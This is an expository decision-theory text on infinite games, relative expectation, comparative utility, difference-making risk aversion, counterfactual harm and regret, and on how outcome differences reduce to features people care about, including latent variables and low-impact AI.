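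The theory can also compare some games that have no expectation. In the Pasadena game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ and so on, which adds up to about 0.69 in that order but can add up to any number if the terms are rearranged. The Altadena game pays one unit more in every state. Neither game has an expected utility, but the expected difference between them is exactly 1, so the theory ranks Altadena higher.

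Many decision theorists would rather exclude such games. An upper limit on utility would do this, because no expectation could then be infinite. Standard axioms imply such a limit, in particular the continuity axiom, which requires that for any prize of middling value, some gamble between a better prize and a worse one is exactly as good. A defender of unbounded utility can reply that someone facing a St Petersburg game has a reason to reject that axiom. Doubting that anyone could pay the prizes does not solve the problem, because any chance above zero of playing the game makes an option's expected utility infinite, as Hájek and Smithson observe in an argument reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An agent that gives a stranger's offer one chance in a trillion of being honest could then no longer rank its ordinary options by expected utility. If that chance and the prize are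 the same whichever ordinary option the agent takes, they cancel in the statewise difference.

Another solution is to use a richer set of numbers. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives the St Petersburg game a definite infinite value, log₂ω, where ω is an infinite number. A 50% chance of playing is then worth half as much as playing for certain, whereas the two are indistinguishable if we call both values ∞. This approach also has to give up the continuity axiom.

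### Games on separate coins

Now suppose that each game has its own coin, which leaves the player's chances of each prize unchanged. A state must specify the toss on which each coin first lands heads, n for St Petersburg and m for Petrograd. The statewise difference is 1 + 2ᵐ − 2ⁿ. Petrograd is infinitely better if we average over m for any fixed n, but infinitely worse if we average over n for any fixed m. The full sum has infinite positive and infinite negative parts, so Colyvan's theory does not rank the games.

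Meacham's repair is to stop pairing outcomes by state. We line up each game's outcomes from lowest to highest, with each one taking up a share of the interval from 0 to 1 equal to its probability. In St Petersburg the bottom half of the interval holds the prize of 2, the next quarter holds 4, and so on. In Petrograd the same stretches hold 3 and 5. Writing qₐ(x) for the utility of option a at position x, the comparison is

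∫₀¹ [qₐ(x) − q_b(x)] dx

The integrand is 1 everywhere, so Petrograd is better by 1 whichever coins are used. Meacham calls the proposal difference minimizing theory, because lining outcomes up by size minimizes the total gap between the two options. The theory also gives the right answer for Smith's coin. The big bet loses 2 over the bottom third of the interval and wins 2 over the rest, while the small bet loses 1 over the bottom half and wins 1 over the top half. Subtracting the small bet from the big bet gives −1 for a third of the interval, +3 for a sixth and +1 for a half, an average of 2/3.

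How we pair the outcomes can determine whether the expected difference exists, but not its value. Simons (1977), in *An Unexpected Expectation*, proved that the expected value of a sum of two variables, when it exists, depends only on their separate distributions. The same holds for a difference, since X − Y is the sum of X and −Y. So if Colyvan's pairing and Meacham's both give a finite number, it is the same number, and Meacham can't choose a pairing to get the answer he wants.

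Some options still cannot be compared by expected difference. Playing the Pasadena game rather than nothing gives infinite gains and infinite losses however we line up the outcomes. Meacham adds a method from Kenny Easwaran, which leaves out differences larger than some limit and then lets the limit grow. Subject to a stability condition, this values the Pasadena game at about 0.69. But if a final coin toss decides whether the player wins or loses a St Petersburg prize, the theory assigns the game no value and permits the player to accept or refuse. Colyvan and Hájek conclude in *Making Ado Without Expectations* that neither relative expectation theory nor a rival by Paul Bartha solves all the problem cases.

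### Stochastic equivalence and its price

Meacham's pairing guarantees stochastic equivalence, the principle that if two options have the same probabilities of yielding the same utilities, either both are permissible or neither is. He thinks this principle is close to the core of prudent choice. If you care only about money, it surely doesn't matter which coin the casino tosses, and it is hard to see what could matter besides how much you might get and how likely you are to get it.

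The principle has odd consequences for infinite games. Suppose that, before the St Petersburg game starts, you can sign up for a final toss that will double your prize or wipe it out. The toss is a fair bet whatever the prize turns out to be. But if you sign up, you have a one-half chance of nothing, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8 and so on. The plain game has the same chances, except that it pays 2 instead of nothing. Meacham's theory therefore values the game with the toss at 1 less than the plain game and forbids you to sign up. Colyvan's theory gives no verdict, because the statewise differences have infinite positive and negative parts.

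Meacham accepts the result. He argues that replacing one prize with a fair double-or-nothing bet on it leaves an option's value unchanged, as does any finite number of such replacements, but that infinitely many may change it. His critics also need to limit the principle to finitely many replacements, because an unending series of double-or-nothing bets can turn a certain gain of 1 into a certain 0.

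A proof by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane is harder to answer. In a version adapted from Meacham's, let S be the St Petersburg prize. Game D adds a final toss that pays 2S on heads and 2 on tails, and game D′ pays 2S on tails and 2 on heads. Each has a one-half chance of paying 2, a quarter chance of paying 4 and so on, exactly like S. So an agent who respects stochastic equivalence will not prefer any of the three to another. But in every state

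(D − S) + (D′ − S) = 2

If swapping S for D and swapping S for D′ are each worth nothing, then two worthless swaps together produce a certain gain of 2 units. This can happen because, as Simons had shown, the expected sum of three variables can depend on their joint distribution.

Meacham replies that having no preference between two options doesn't make them equal in value. The gamble D − S has infinite gains and losses, and his theory can't compare it with zero. If the two were equal, improving the gamble by 1 would make it better than zero, but it doesn't. The proof works only if "neither is preferred" carries over from one pair of options to the next, and Meacham denies that it does. Anyone who expects a decision theory to rank every pair of options will see this as a drawback, but no theory that leaves some differences undefined meets that expectation.

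### Three options and the best rival

With finite utilities, having more options is harmless if the agent compares them in pairs. If a beats b by 2 on average and b beats c by 3, then a beats c by 5. Robert's rule, expected comparative utility, instead measures each option against the best *other* option in each state. Take two equally likely states and three options:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility | Score in state 1 | Score in state 2 | Average score |
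|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 − 5.5 = +4.5 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −2.75 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 10 − 5.5 = +4.5 | −2.75 |
| c | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 − 10 = −4.5 | 5.5 − 10 = −4.5 | −4.5 |

When all three options are available, option c has the highest expected utility but the lowest comparative score. If we remove b, a leads c by 4.5 in state 1 and trails it by 5.5 in state 2, so a scores −0.5 on average and c wins with +0.5. By this ranking, the agent should choose a over c when b is available, and c over a when it isn't.

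We can see where the reversal comes from by rewriting the score. Let M be the highest utility available in each state, and let an option's winning margin be its lead over the runner-up in states where it comes first, and zero elsewhere. Then

score(a) = EU(a) − E[M] + E[winning margin of a]

E[M] is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking depends on expected utility plus a bonus that grows with the margin by which an option comes first. Option a gets a bonus of 2.25, and c gets none because it never comes first. If b is removed, c comes first in state 2 and gets a bonus of 2.75.

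Correlation now affects the choice. If b pays its 10 in state 1, as a does, instead of in state 2, no option's own probabilities or utilities change. But c now comes first in state 2, so its score rises from −4.5 to +0.5 and it wins. The rule can even rank two options with identical prospects differently. If b's 10 is moved back to state 2, and c is replaced with an option d that pays 9 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, then b scores 0 and a scores −4.5, because d reduces a's winning margin but not b's. Robert's rule therefore violates stochastic equivalence even when all totals are finite.

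### Is dependence on the menu a defect?

Robert's argument starts with choices under certainty. If option a is worth 100 and its two rivals are worth −100, passing it up loses 200. If the rivals are worth 99, passing it up loses only 1. Robert concludes that a is more worthy of choice in the first situation, and that its lead over the best rival measures how much more. He then adds a principle that Ralph Wedgwood named after Gandalf, under which an agent should compare options only within each state and ignore how good or bad the state itself is. Averaging the leads over the states gives Robert's rule. He prefers the best rival as a benchmark to the one in simple regret theories because those theories give the best option a score of zero however far ahead it is.

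Wedgwood's principle can't settle the matter, because expected utility satisfies it too. Adding 1,000 to the value of every option in one state leaves every expected difference between two options unchanged. Robert's conclusion therefore depends on averaging each option's lead over its best rival. Under certainty, this still selects the best option, since that option also has the largest lead. A defender of expected utility can agree that a large lead makes it more important to choose correctly, but deny that the best option in a state should get extra value when we average over states.

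Paul Bartha objected to Robert's rule with the case of an assassin who must choose between poison and a dagger. In three equally likely venues, the poison is worth 12, 6 and 6, and the dagger 3, 12 and 12, so the dagger wins by both Robert's rule and expected utility. Then the assassin notices a second, bulkier dagger, worth 3, 11 and 12. It is never better than the first dagger and is worse in one venue. By Robert's rule, the assassin should now use the poison.

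In an earlier version of this case, the options were pressing a green button or a red one, and the extra option was pressing the red one with a different finger. Robert replied that if we describe the options fully, pressing the green button also has two versions, and the original ranking returns. This reply doesn't work for the daggers, because there really are only three weapons. Robert admits that the verdict is counterintuitive but stands by it. He says people find it absurd because they are thinking about which option it is rational to *prefer*, when the question is which one is worthy of choice.

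This defence creates a difficulty because Robert accepts that expected utility is the correct standard for preference. In the three-option case above, the agent is therefore right to prefer c to both a and b, yet ought to choose a or b. The presence of b might matter if the agent would regret passing it up, but that regret would change the utilities of a and c, which Robert keeps fixed.

Another objection, from Douglas Lackey, is that anyone could steer the agent by adding dummy options. Robert suggests ignoring outcomes whose probability is very close to zero, so that far-fetched additions have no effect. But someone could still steer the agent by adding a second dagger to the kit, since each venue has a probability of one third.

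Long-run results also count against the rule. Robert argues that over many independent repetitions of the same choice, an agent should accumulate as much comparative utility as possible. He conjectures that his rule and expected utility always agree in such sequences, and leaves the proof to others. The three-option case is a counterexample. If the agent faces it a thousand times, with the state drawn independently each time, expected utility recommends c every time and Robert's rule recommends a or b. Choosing c yields 5,500 units in total, while choosing a yields about 5,000 but ranks higher under Robert's rule.

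## What if the agent cares about the difference itself?

A donor who wants to be responsible for some of the good in the world, or a doctor who especially wants to avoid killing a patient, may deliberately depart from the expected-utility ranking. But such a preference can work against the person's own aims, and it may depend on facts nobody can observe.

### Two ways to make a difference

Greaves and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "making a difference". One is direct causal impact, the good that an agent brings about personally, which Jacinta increased by jumping into the pond ahead of a better rescuer. The other is the counterfactual difference, which in her case was negative. The two can also diverge in the choice of a career. In their example, an animal lover could work in a shelter, or take a job in a bank and donate enough to hire three shelter workers. The bank job does more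 for the animals, even though the banker doesn't help them directly.

Comparing outcomes is closer to benevolence, but it can still produce strange wishes, such as Jon's hope for a severe landslide because he could save more people. Greaves and colleagues test this wish by imagining that Jon has a disease. A severe form would take 20 years off his life, and therapy could restore 6 of them. A mild form would take 3 years, and therapy could restore 2. It would be crazy for Jon to hope for the severe form just so that therapy could restore more years, since he would die 13 years earlier than with the mild form. They concede that the wish can't make him act badly. If he could control the landslide's severity, that would be part of the difference he made, and he would choose the mild one.

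### Disliking risk in one's own contribution

Uncertainty makes the problem more serious. Mustafa, another of their characters, has $1,000 to give to a charity that distributes bed nets or one that treats children for worms. He thinks that the nets do slightly more good on average, but that each charity has a 50 per cent chance of doing no good in the long run. If he splits the money, the chance that he achieves nothing falls to perhaps 25 per cent. Evie is convinced that reducing the risk of human extinction does the most good on average, but the chance that her $1,000 prevents an extinction may be one in a trillion trillion. Many donors in Mustafa's position split their money, and many in Evie's give to global health instead. They often say that the alternative is too risky.

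This explanation works only if the agent dislikes risk in their own contribution. An agent with this difference-making risk aversion prefers a certain difference to an uncertain one with the same average. An agent who dislikes risk in how good the *world* is might have more reason than others to guard against extinction, though Greaves and colleagues note that they could also have less.

They show what is wrong with difference-making risk aversion using a case called "Swap and sweeten". A fair coin decides how good the world will be under each of four options, and x is a small positive amount:

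| Option | Goodness if heads | Goodness if tails | Difference if heads | Difference if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | +10 | +10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |
| C | 10 | 20 | 0 | +20 |

A and C each give a one-half chance of 10 and a one-half chance of 20. They differ only in which side of the coin gives which result, so someone who cares about the world has no reason to prefer one to the other. B is the same as C with a bonus of x on tails, so B is better than C. Since C is as good as A, B must also be better than A.

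B stochastically dominates A, which means that B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of goodness, and more likely to reach at least one level. Both options are certain to reach 10 and have a one-half chance of reaching 20, but only B can reach 20 + x.

An agent who dislikes risk in the difference, however, strictly prefers A to C. A makes a difference of 10 for certain, while C makes a difference of 0 or 20, which has the same average but more spread. If a tiny bonus can't overturn a strict preference, the agent also prefers A to B when x is small enough.

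To see how large x can be, suppose the agent maximises the average square root of the difference. A is then worth √10, and B is worth ½√(20 + x). The agent prefers A if

√(20 + x) < 2√10, which means 20 + x < 40, or x < 20

The 2022 working paper gives the threshold as 2.5, which understates the problem. With x = 19, the agent still chooses A, even though A leaves the world at 20 or 10, an average of 15, and B leaves it at 10 or 39, an average of 24.5.

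Risk aversion alone does not cause this problem. If the agent takes the square root of the goodness of the whole world, A is worth ½(√20 + √10) and B is worth ½(√10 + √(20 + x)), so the agent prefers B for any positive x. Maximising the expected difference, which Greaves and colleagues accept as harmless, also favours B, because B's average difference is 10 + x/2 and A's is 10.

### Two donors who do worse together

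Greaves and colleagues also describe two donors who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves 2 lives. The risky one saves 5 or none, and a single coin toss decides which donor's risky project succeeds and which fails. Together, the donors save 4 lives if both choose the safe project and 5 if both choose the risky one, however the coin lands.

Suppose each donor maximises the average square root of the lives he or she saves. The safe project is then worth √2, about 1.41, and the risky one ½√5, about 1.12. Each donor therefore chooses the safe project, whatever he or she expects the other to do, and one more person dies than if both had chosen the risky one.

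Benevolent people can also end up with a worse result than they could have had because of false beliefs, poor communication or a disagreement about the facts. For example, two friends who want to meet for lunch may go to different restaurants because each is wrong about the other's plans. Greaves and colleagues prove that such results are avoidable if everyone has the same utilities and probabilities and maximises expected utility. The combination of choices with the highest expected utility is then stable, because nobody can improve on it by changing only their own choice. The two donors agree about the coin and the number of lives at stake, yet their only stable combination is the worse one. Greaves and colleagues therefore blame the donors' preferences.

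They admit that the argument isn't conclusive. Two people who care only about the total good, but dislike risk in it to different degrees, can fail in the same way. The donors could also avoid this failure by caring about the risk in what they achieve *together*, but it would then be hard to explain why the group should include only those two and not everybody.

Donors who dislike unknown probabilities face a similar problem. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn from each urn. Two donors each choose an urn, and one wins if her urn's ball is black, the other if hers is red. A win saves 10 lives with the first urn and slightly more with the second. If both choose the second urn, exactly one of them wins, so they are certain to save the larger number of lives. But each donor considers only her own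 chance of winning, which is unknown with the second urn, and if she dislikes that enough, she picks the first.

St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, has some sympathy for difference-making risk aversion but objects that it privileges a default option. Such risk aversion may also favour inaction, because almost anything we do could backfire, while doing nothing makes a difference of exactly zero. A defender might answer that people know more about what their own actions change than about how good the world is. That is a good reason to compare options by their differences, but it doesn't explain why anyone should dislike risk in them. Greaves and colleagues consider whether the wish for a meaningful life could justify the preference. They claim that it can't be pure benevolence, but not that it is always wrong to have it.

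### Counting harm for more than benefit

The doctor's preference has a different structure. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a standard account in philosophy, by which an action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. They turn this into a quantity. Let Uₐ be a patient's utility under action a, and let U₀ be the same patient's utility under a default action, such as no treatment. Then

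expected harm of a = E[max(0, U₀ − Uₐ)]

expected benefit of a = E[max(0, Uₐ − U₀)]

Harm is measured only in cases where the patient would have done better under the default, and benefit only in cases where the patient would have done worse. In any single case, benefit minus harm is Uₐ − U₀, so expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any extra harm that brings an equal extra benefit.

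Their medical example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, of whom half survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. If the effect of a treatment doesn't depend on whether the patient would have survived untreated, the results are:

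| | Survival | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Both treatments save the same number of people, but one patient in ten dies because of treatment 2 and would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures how strongly the agent wants to avoid causing harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

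Ordinary risk aversion can't replace a penalty on harm. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant manages an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to the return whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variance never makes that trade, and if the penalty is large enough it cancels the investment, because the assistant treats the market's fluctuations as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm compares each result with what the investor would have received anyway, so it never reduces the average return.

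Avoiding harm may require giving up little benefit. Richens and colleagues used a published model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole to compare each dose with no dose. Lowering the dose from the most effective level could reduce expected harm by 90 per cent while losing only 2 per cent of the improvement in symptoms.

### Can a reward for outcomes teach an agent to avoid harm?

The main theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that a designer can't, in general, avoid this calculation by giving a lower reward for deaths under treatment 2. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome. They argue that, for any factual objective, the environment can change so that the agent takes a needlessly harmful action, even if it learns afresh there. An action is needlessly harmful if another one has at least as high an expected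 utility and causes less harm. The theorem assumes that outcomes matter enough to the patient that no action is better than another regardless of their results.

To see why, suppose the two treatments swap mechanisms, so that treatment 1 now cures 80 per cent of patients and kills 20 per cent, while treatment 2 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest. Survival is still 80 per cent under both. Each treatment therefore has the same average under a factual objective as before, so an agent that chose treatment 1 still chooses it, although it is now harmful. An agent that chose treatment 2 was already causing needless harm before the swap. The argument doesn't cover an agent that always takes the default. Such an agent never harms or helps anyone by this definition, because we would be comparing the default with itself.

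### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, argue that giving harm extra weight can lead to absurd advice. A player must fire one of two guns, each with one bullet. The usual gun has six chambers and the alternative has seven. Suppose we score a switch to the seven-chamber gun as +½ if it saves the player's life and −1 if it kills a player who would otherwise have lived. If the two guns are independent, there are four cases:

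| With six chambers | With seven chambers | Probability | Score for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 5/6 × 6/7 = 30/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/6 × 1/7 = 1/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Lives | 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 | +½ |
| Lives | Dies | 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 | −1 |

The expected score is

½ × 6/42 − 1 × 5/42 = −2/42 = −1/21

So the player should keep the six-chamber gun, even though switching reduces the chance of death from 1/6 to 1/7.

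The result depends on the assumption of independence, which *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) also makes in a theory of counterfactuals that doesn't require determinism. Let k be the probability that switching kills a player who would have lived. Switching raises the overall chance of survival by 1/42, so it must save a life with probability k + 1/42. The expected score is then

½(k + 1/42) − k = 1/84 − k/2

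With independent guns k is 5/42, which gives −1/21. If k were 0, the score would be positive.

Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest keeping the extra weight on harm but changing the order of the calculation. We first work out the player's chance of survival with each gun, then apply the rule that gains count half. Switching then scores ½(6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84. They think this is right for roulette because the spin of the cylinder has nothing to do with who the player is.

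Gelman and Mikhaeil accept the original calculation in a case with the same numbers. Suppose that an antidote for a deadly snakebite fails in the one-sixth of people who have a certain gene. A new antidote fails in the one-seventh who have a different gene, and the two genes are independent. Switching kills particular people whom the old antidote would have saved, and a doctor may object to that. The boundary between this case and roulette isn't always clear. If a company must lose either the customers whose Social Security numbers are divisible by 6 or those whose numbers are divisible by 7, the losers are fixed in advance, but nothing about them matters to the choice. Gelman and Mikhaeil would treat this case like roulette. Whether a death counts as harm to an identifiable person therefore depends partly on how we describe the situation.

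### Three treatments in a circle

Another objection is that comparisons of harm can go round in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent a tuberculosis clinic with six possible outcomes, ranked from worst to best: death (1), extensive drug resistance (2), milder drug resistance (3), latent disease (4), a cure with side effects (5) and a cure without them (6). The treatments have these results:

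| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 with probability 1/6, 4 with probability 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 or 5, each with probability 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 with probability 5/6, 6 with probability 1/6 |

Suppose the clinic adopts a new treatment if it leaves at least as many patients better off as worse off. Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, so the clinic adopts strong antibiotics. Between 1/2 and 2/3 do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, so the clinic switches to weak antibiotics. But between 2/3 and 5/6 do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so under this rule the clinic should stop treating anyone, which is where it began.

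The rule goes wrong because it counts patients and ignores how much each gains or loses, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea. Expected utility can't rank the treatments in a circle, since it gives each one a single number, but the clinic still has to choose the utilities. Strong antibiotics are best if the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, but no treatment is best if they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10.

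The measure proposed by Richens and colleagues also avoids the circle. It accounts for the size of each loss and compares every treatment with the same default, so each treatment again gets a single number. Sawant and Stensrud's clinic, by contrast, changes its baseline whenever it adopts a new treatment.

### Preferences over everything that could have happened

Koch and colleagues replied to both objections in 2026. In ordinary decision theory, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says that an agent maximises the expectation of some utility exactly when its preferences obey four axioms. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must not be circular. If it prefers one gamble to another, it must still prefer it when we mix the same third gamble into both in the same proportion. Small enough changes in probability must not overturn a strict preference.

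Koch and colleagues apply these axioms to outcomes that include what would have happened under the options not taken. If a patient may receive either of two drugs, an outcome consists of the drug chosen, its result and the result the other drug would have had. "Died on the new drug, would have lived on the old one" is then a different outcome from "died on the new drug, would have died on the old one too". They prove that preferences over gambles on these outcomes obey the four axioms exactly when the agent maximises an expected counterfactual utility. An ordinary utility requires a fifth axiom, that what would have happened under the options not taken doesn't matter.

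The mathematics is the original theorem applied to a longer list of outcomes, but the longer list removes the alleged incoherence. In the tuberculosis case, choosing strong antibiotics over no treatment and choosing them over weak antibiotics now count as different outcomes, so no outcome is ranked above itself.

A critic can say that this only relabels the problem, because the clinic still has to decide what to prescribe. Koch and colleagues answer that a clinic with three treatments should use a utility that compares all three at once. Each treatment then has one expected value and the circle disappears, although the ranking of two treatments may depend on the third. If the clinic insists on comparing them in pairs, their own results support the critics. They show that pairwise choices are free of circles under every possible correlation only if the utility has the form

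u(actual outcome) + h(both outcomes)

where h is the same whichever option the agent chooses. Since h cancels in the comparison, the agent ranks any two options by ordinary expected utility.

They reply to the roulette example that the same numbers can lead to a sensible choice in other cases. Suppose a judge must either release a defendant or impose cash bail, and police would rearrest 1/6 of released defendants before trial and 1/7 of those given bail. If a defendant's outcomes under the two options are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14 per cent of defendants and causes one for about 12 per cent. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it might reasonably choose release. The roulette player has no such reason, so the judge's utility isn't appropriate for roulette.

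Koch and colleagues also reject Gelman and Mikhaeil's repair. Let y₀ and y₁ be 1 if the player lives with the six-chamber and seven-chamber guns, and 0 otherwise. We can write the score for switching as "½ if y₀ < y₁, and −1 if y₀ > y₁", or as

½(1 − y₀)y₁ − y₀(1 − y₁)

The two versions agree whenever y₀ and y₁ are 0 or 1. But if we insert the survival probabilities 5/6 and 6/7, switching is better under the first version, while the second gives −1/21 again. Whether the repair works therefore depends on how we write the utility. Under the first version, the choice depends only on which gun has the higher survival rate, so the special weight on harm has no effect.

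### Regret and the Allais paradox

Counterfactual utilities may also help to explain choices that people make. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a version of the Allais paradox, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). The second implies that 0.25 × u(3,000) is less than 0.2 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by 0.25 makes u(3,000) less than 0.8 × u(4,000), which contradicts the first choice, so no utility function for money fits both.

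Regret theory, which David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, adds a feeling about the option not taken. In Bell's version, as Koch and colleagues present it, an agent who receives y when the other option would have paid z has utility

y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − z))

The sum of the last two terms is positive if the agent got the better result and negative if it got the worse one. Because of the exponential, the penalty for regret grows much faster than the reward for rejoicing. With λ = 0.003, the penalty is about 19 units for missing out on $1,000, about 8,100 for $3,000 and about 163,000 for $4,000.

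In the first choice, the gamble has a 20 per cent chance of leaving the agent with nothing when it could have had $3,000. The agent takes the certain option because the most it can miss out on is $1,000. In the second choice, if the lotteries are independent, picking the $4,000 lottery has a 20 per cent chance of missing out on $3,000, while picking the $3,000 lottery has a 15 per cent chance of missing out on $4,000. Missing out on $4,000 is much worse for the agent, so it picks the $4,000 lottery, as most people did.

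The second choice is the same as the first, except that the agent has only a 25 per cent chance of playing the chosen lottery. If gambles are described only by the chances of winning each amount of money, the axiom about mixing in a third gamble requires the same preference in both choices. The fuller description gives the second choice an outcome that the first lacks, namely receiving nothing when the other lottery would have paid $4,000, so the axiom no longer requires the preferences to match.

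The explanation is possible, but it is hard to believe that missing out on $4,000 hurts forty times as much as receiving $4,000 pleases. The theory also makes a prediction about a two-stage version of the choice, in which one draw decides whether the agent plays at all, and an agent who gets to play then faces the first pair of options. The chances of money are the same as in the second choice, but an agent who chooses the $3,000 option can't end up with nothing when the other option would have paid $4,000. An agent with Bell's utility should therefore go back to preferring the $3,000.

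### Why data can't usually supply the answer

To apply any of these utilities, the agent has to know how the results of different options are related in the same person. As with Ted's cancer, group data can't show this. A trial shows how many people survive under each treatment, but not whether the same people would survive under each one.

The effect can be large. In the example from Richens and colleagues, a perfect trial would find 50 per cent survival without treatment and 80 per cent with either treatment. These figures are consistent with any expected harm from 0, if everyone who dies on the treatment would have died anyway, to 0.2, if all of them would have lived. Since the figures are the same for both treatments, the doctor can't learn from the trial which one kills people, and needs a causal model of how the treatments work. Similarly, the survival rates in roulette are consistent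 with any k from 0 to 1/7, so the score for switching could be anywhere from +1/84 to −5/84.

One response is to calculate the whole range and choose the option with the best worst case. This is cautious but may not settle the choice. In the tuberculosis example, Sawant and Stensrud find that if harm counts more than benefit but less than twice as much, the trial can't show whether strong antibiotics are better than nothing. Researchers can narrow the range by assuming, for example, that healthier patients do better under every treatment. But no experiment can test such an assumption, because it concerns outcomes that never occur together. Information about each patient, such as age or test results, may help when the only possible outcomes are life and death, but it doesn't guarantee an exact answer.

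Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn have called the counterfactual approach to treatment decisions "dangerously misguided". Koch and colleagues reply that statisticians should help people pursue their goals and not tell them which goals to have. That is a fair answer about values, but it doesn't help a doctor whose goal depends on a number that no trial can provide.

Additive utilities are the exception. A utility is additive if it is a sum of terms that each depend on the result of only one option. For two options it has the form

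v(d, y₀, y₁) = v₀(d, y₀) + v₁(d, y₁)

where d is the option chosen. Because averages are linear, the agent needs only the separate distributions of y₀ and y₁, and a trial can estimate both. The score for harm in roulette contains the product y₀(1 − y₁), whose average depends on how the two results go together. Koch and Imai proved in 2025 that additive utilities are the only ones whose expectation such data always determine.

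With two options, though, additivity removes the asymmetry that the doctor wanted. The advantage of option 1 over option 0 is

[v₁(1, y₁) − v₁(0, y₁)] − [v₀(0, y₀) − v₀(1, y₀)]

The first bracket depends only on the result of option 1, and the second only on the result of option 0. We can therefore treat the brackets as ordinary utilities of the two options without changing the agent's choices.

With three or more options, an additive utility can make the choice between two of them depend on how a third would have turned out. In an example adapted from Koch and colleagues, a health agency can send one of three teams to a village. It scores sending team A as 1 if team C would have failed there and 0 if C would have succeeded. It scores sending team B as 1 if B succeeds, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise. If C would succeed a quarter of the time, A averages 3/4 and beats B, which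 averages 1/2. If C would succeed three quarters of the time, A averages 1/4 and loses to B. No ordinary utility can reproduce this reversal, because A's and B's own prospects are the same in both cases. The agency can still learn every number it needs from separate records of how often each team succeeds.

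## How is a difference between futures reduced to features the agent cares about?

The health agency recorded only whether the team it sent to each village succeeded, but the complete futures differ in far more than that. If team A goes instead of team B, its members and vehicles disturb the air and dust differently, and within a year almost every particle in the village is in a different place than it would have been. The same would be true if the agency sent the same team by another road. We therefore can't distinguish a successful visit from a failed one by counting displaced particles.

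Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, regard this reduction as the fundamental challenge in measuring an action's effect. It hardly matters if a president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would have been, but other rearrangements of atoms matter enormously. The agent needs the list of features φ to tell them apart.

### Utility over things nobody observes

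Sense data are also unsuitable as features. A donor wants children she will never meet to be healthy, not just to look healthy in photographs. Their health is a latent variable in her world model, since she infers it and never observes it directly. In the forum post *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human utility is mostly a function of such variables, and that it depends on their true values rather than anyone's estimates of them.

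If we confuse what people care about with what they can see, we can reward concealment. Suppose somebody shows you pictures of two possible worlds and asks you to rank them. In one world a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so you rank the worlds equally. A machine that learns your values from such rankings may conclude that you only mind genocides you can see. Watching how you behave doesn't solve the problem, because it can't show how much you value the happiness of people your choices never affect.

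A latent variable may also match nothing in the world. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose a villager leaves out a bowl of rice for her ancestors' ghosts. The rice is worth 1 to her, and in her world model the ghosts' pleasure is worth 3, so the counterfactual difference is +2. A helper with a better model has no variable for ghosts. If the helper deletes that term, the difference is −1. If the helper decides that the villager really values remembering her ancestors, the difference may be positive again. If the helper adopts her model, it will get the values right but make bad predictions.

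Wentworth concludes that a helper has to use either a model that predicts badly or one in which the person's utility isn't defined. The problem doesn't arise for every variable. Trees, for example, are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tells us something about the next, so even an alien with a very different world model could recognise what the word refers to. Where there is no such pattern, people have some practice in giving up a belief and deciding which of the associated values to keep. But the villager has to make that decision herself and can't leave it to a calculation of differences.

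### When can feature differences be added?

The simplest utility over features is a weighted sum, w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ and so on. The counterfactual difference is then

Δ(a) = Σ wᵢ × (E[φᵢ(F(a))] − E[φᵢ(F(b))])

Any feature that has the same average in both futures drops out. Because averages are linear, the agent can also forecast each feature separately.

This requires the value of a change in one feature to be the same whatever the levels of the others. For two features, the condition is

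u(x′, y) − u(x, y) = u(x′, y′) − u(x, y′)

for all values of x, x′, y and y′. If it holds, we can pick any reference levels x₀ and y₀ and write

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + [u(x₀, y) − u(x₀, y₀)]

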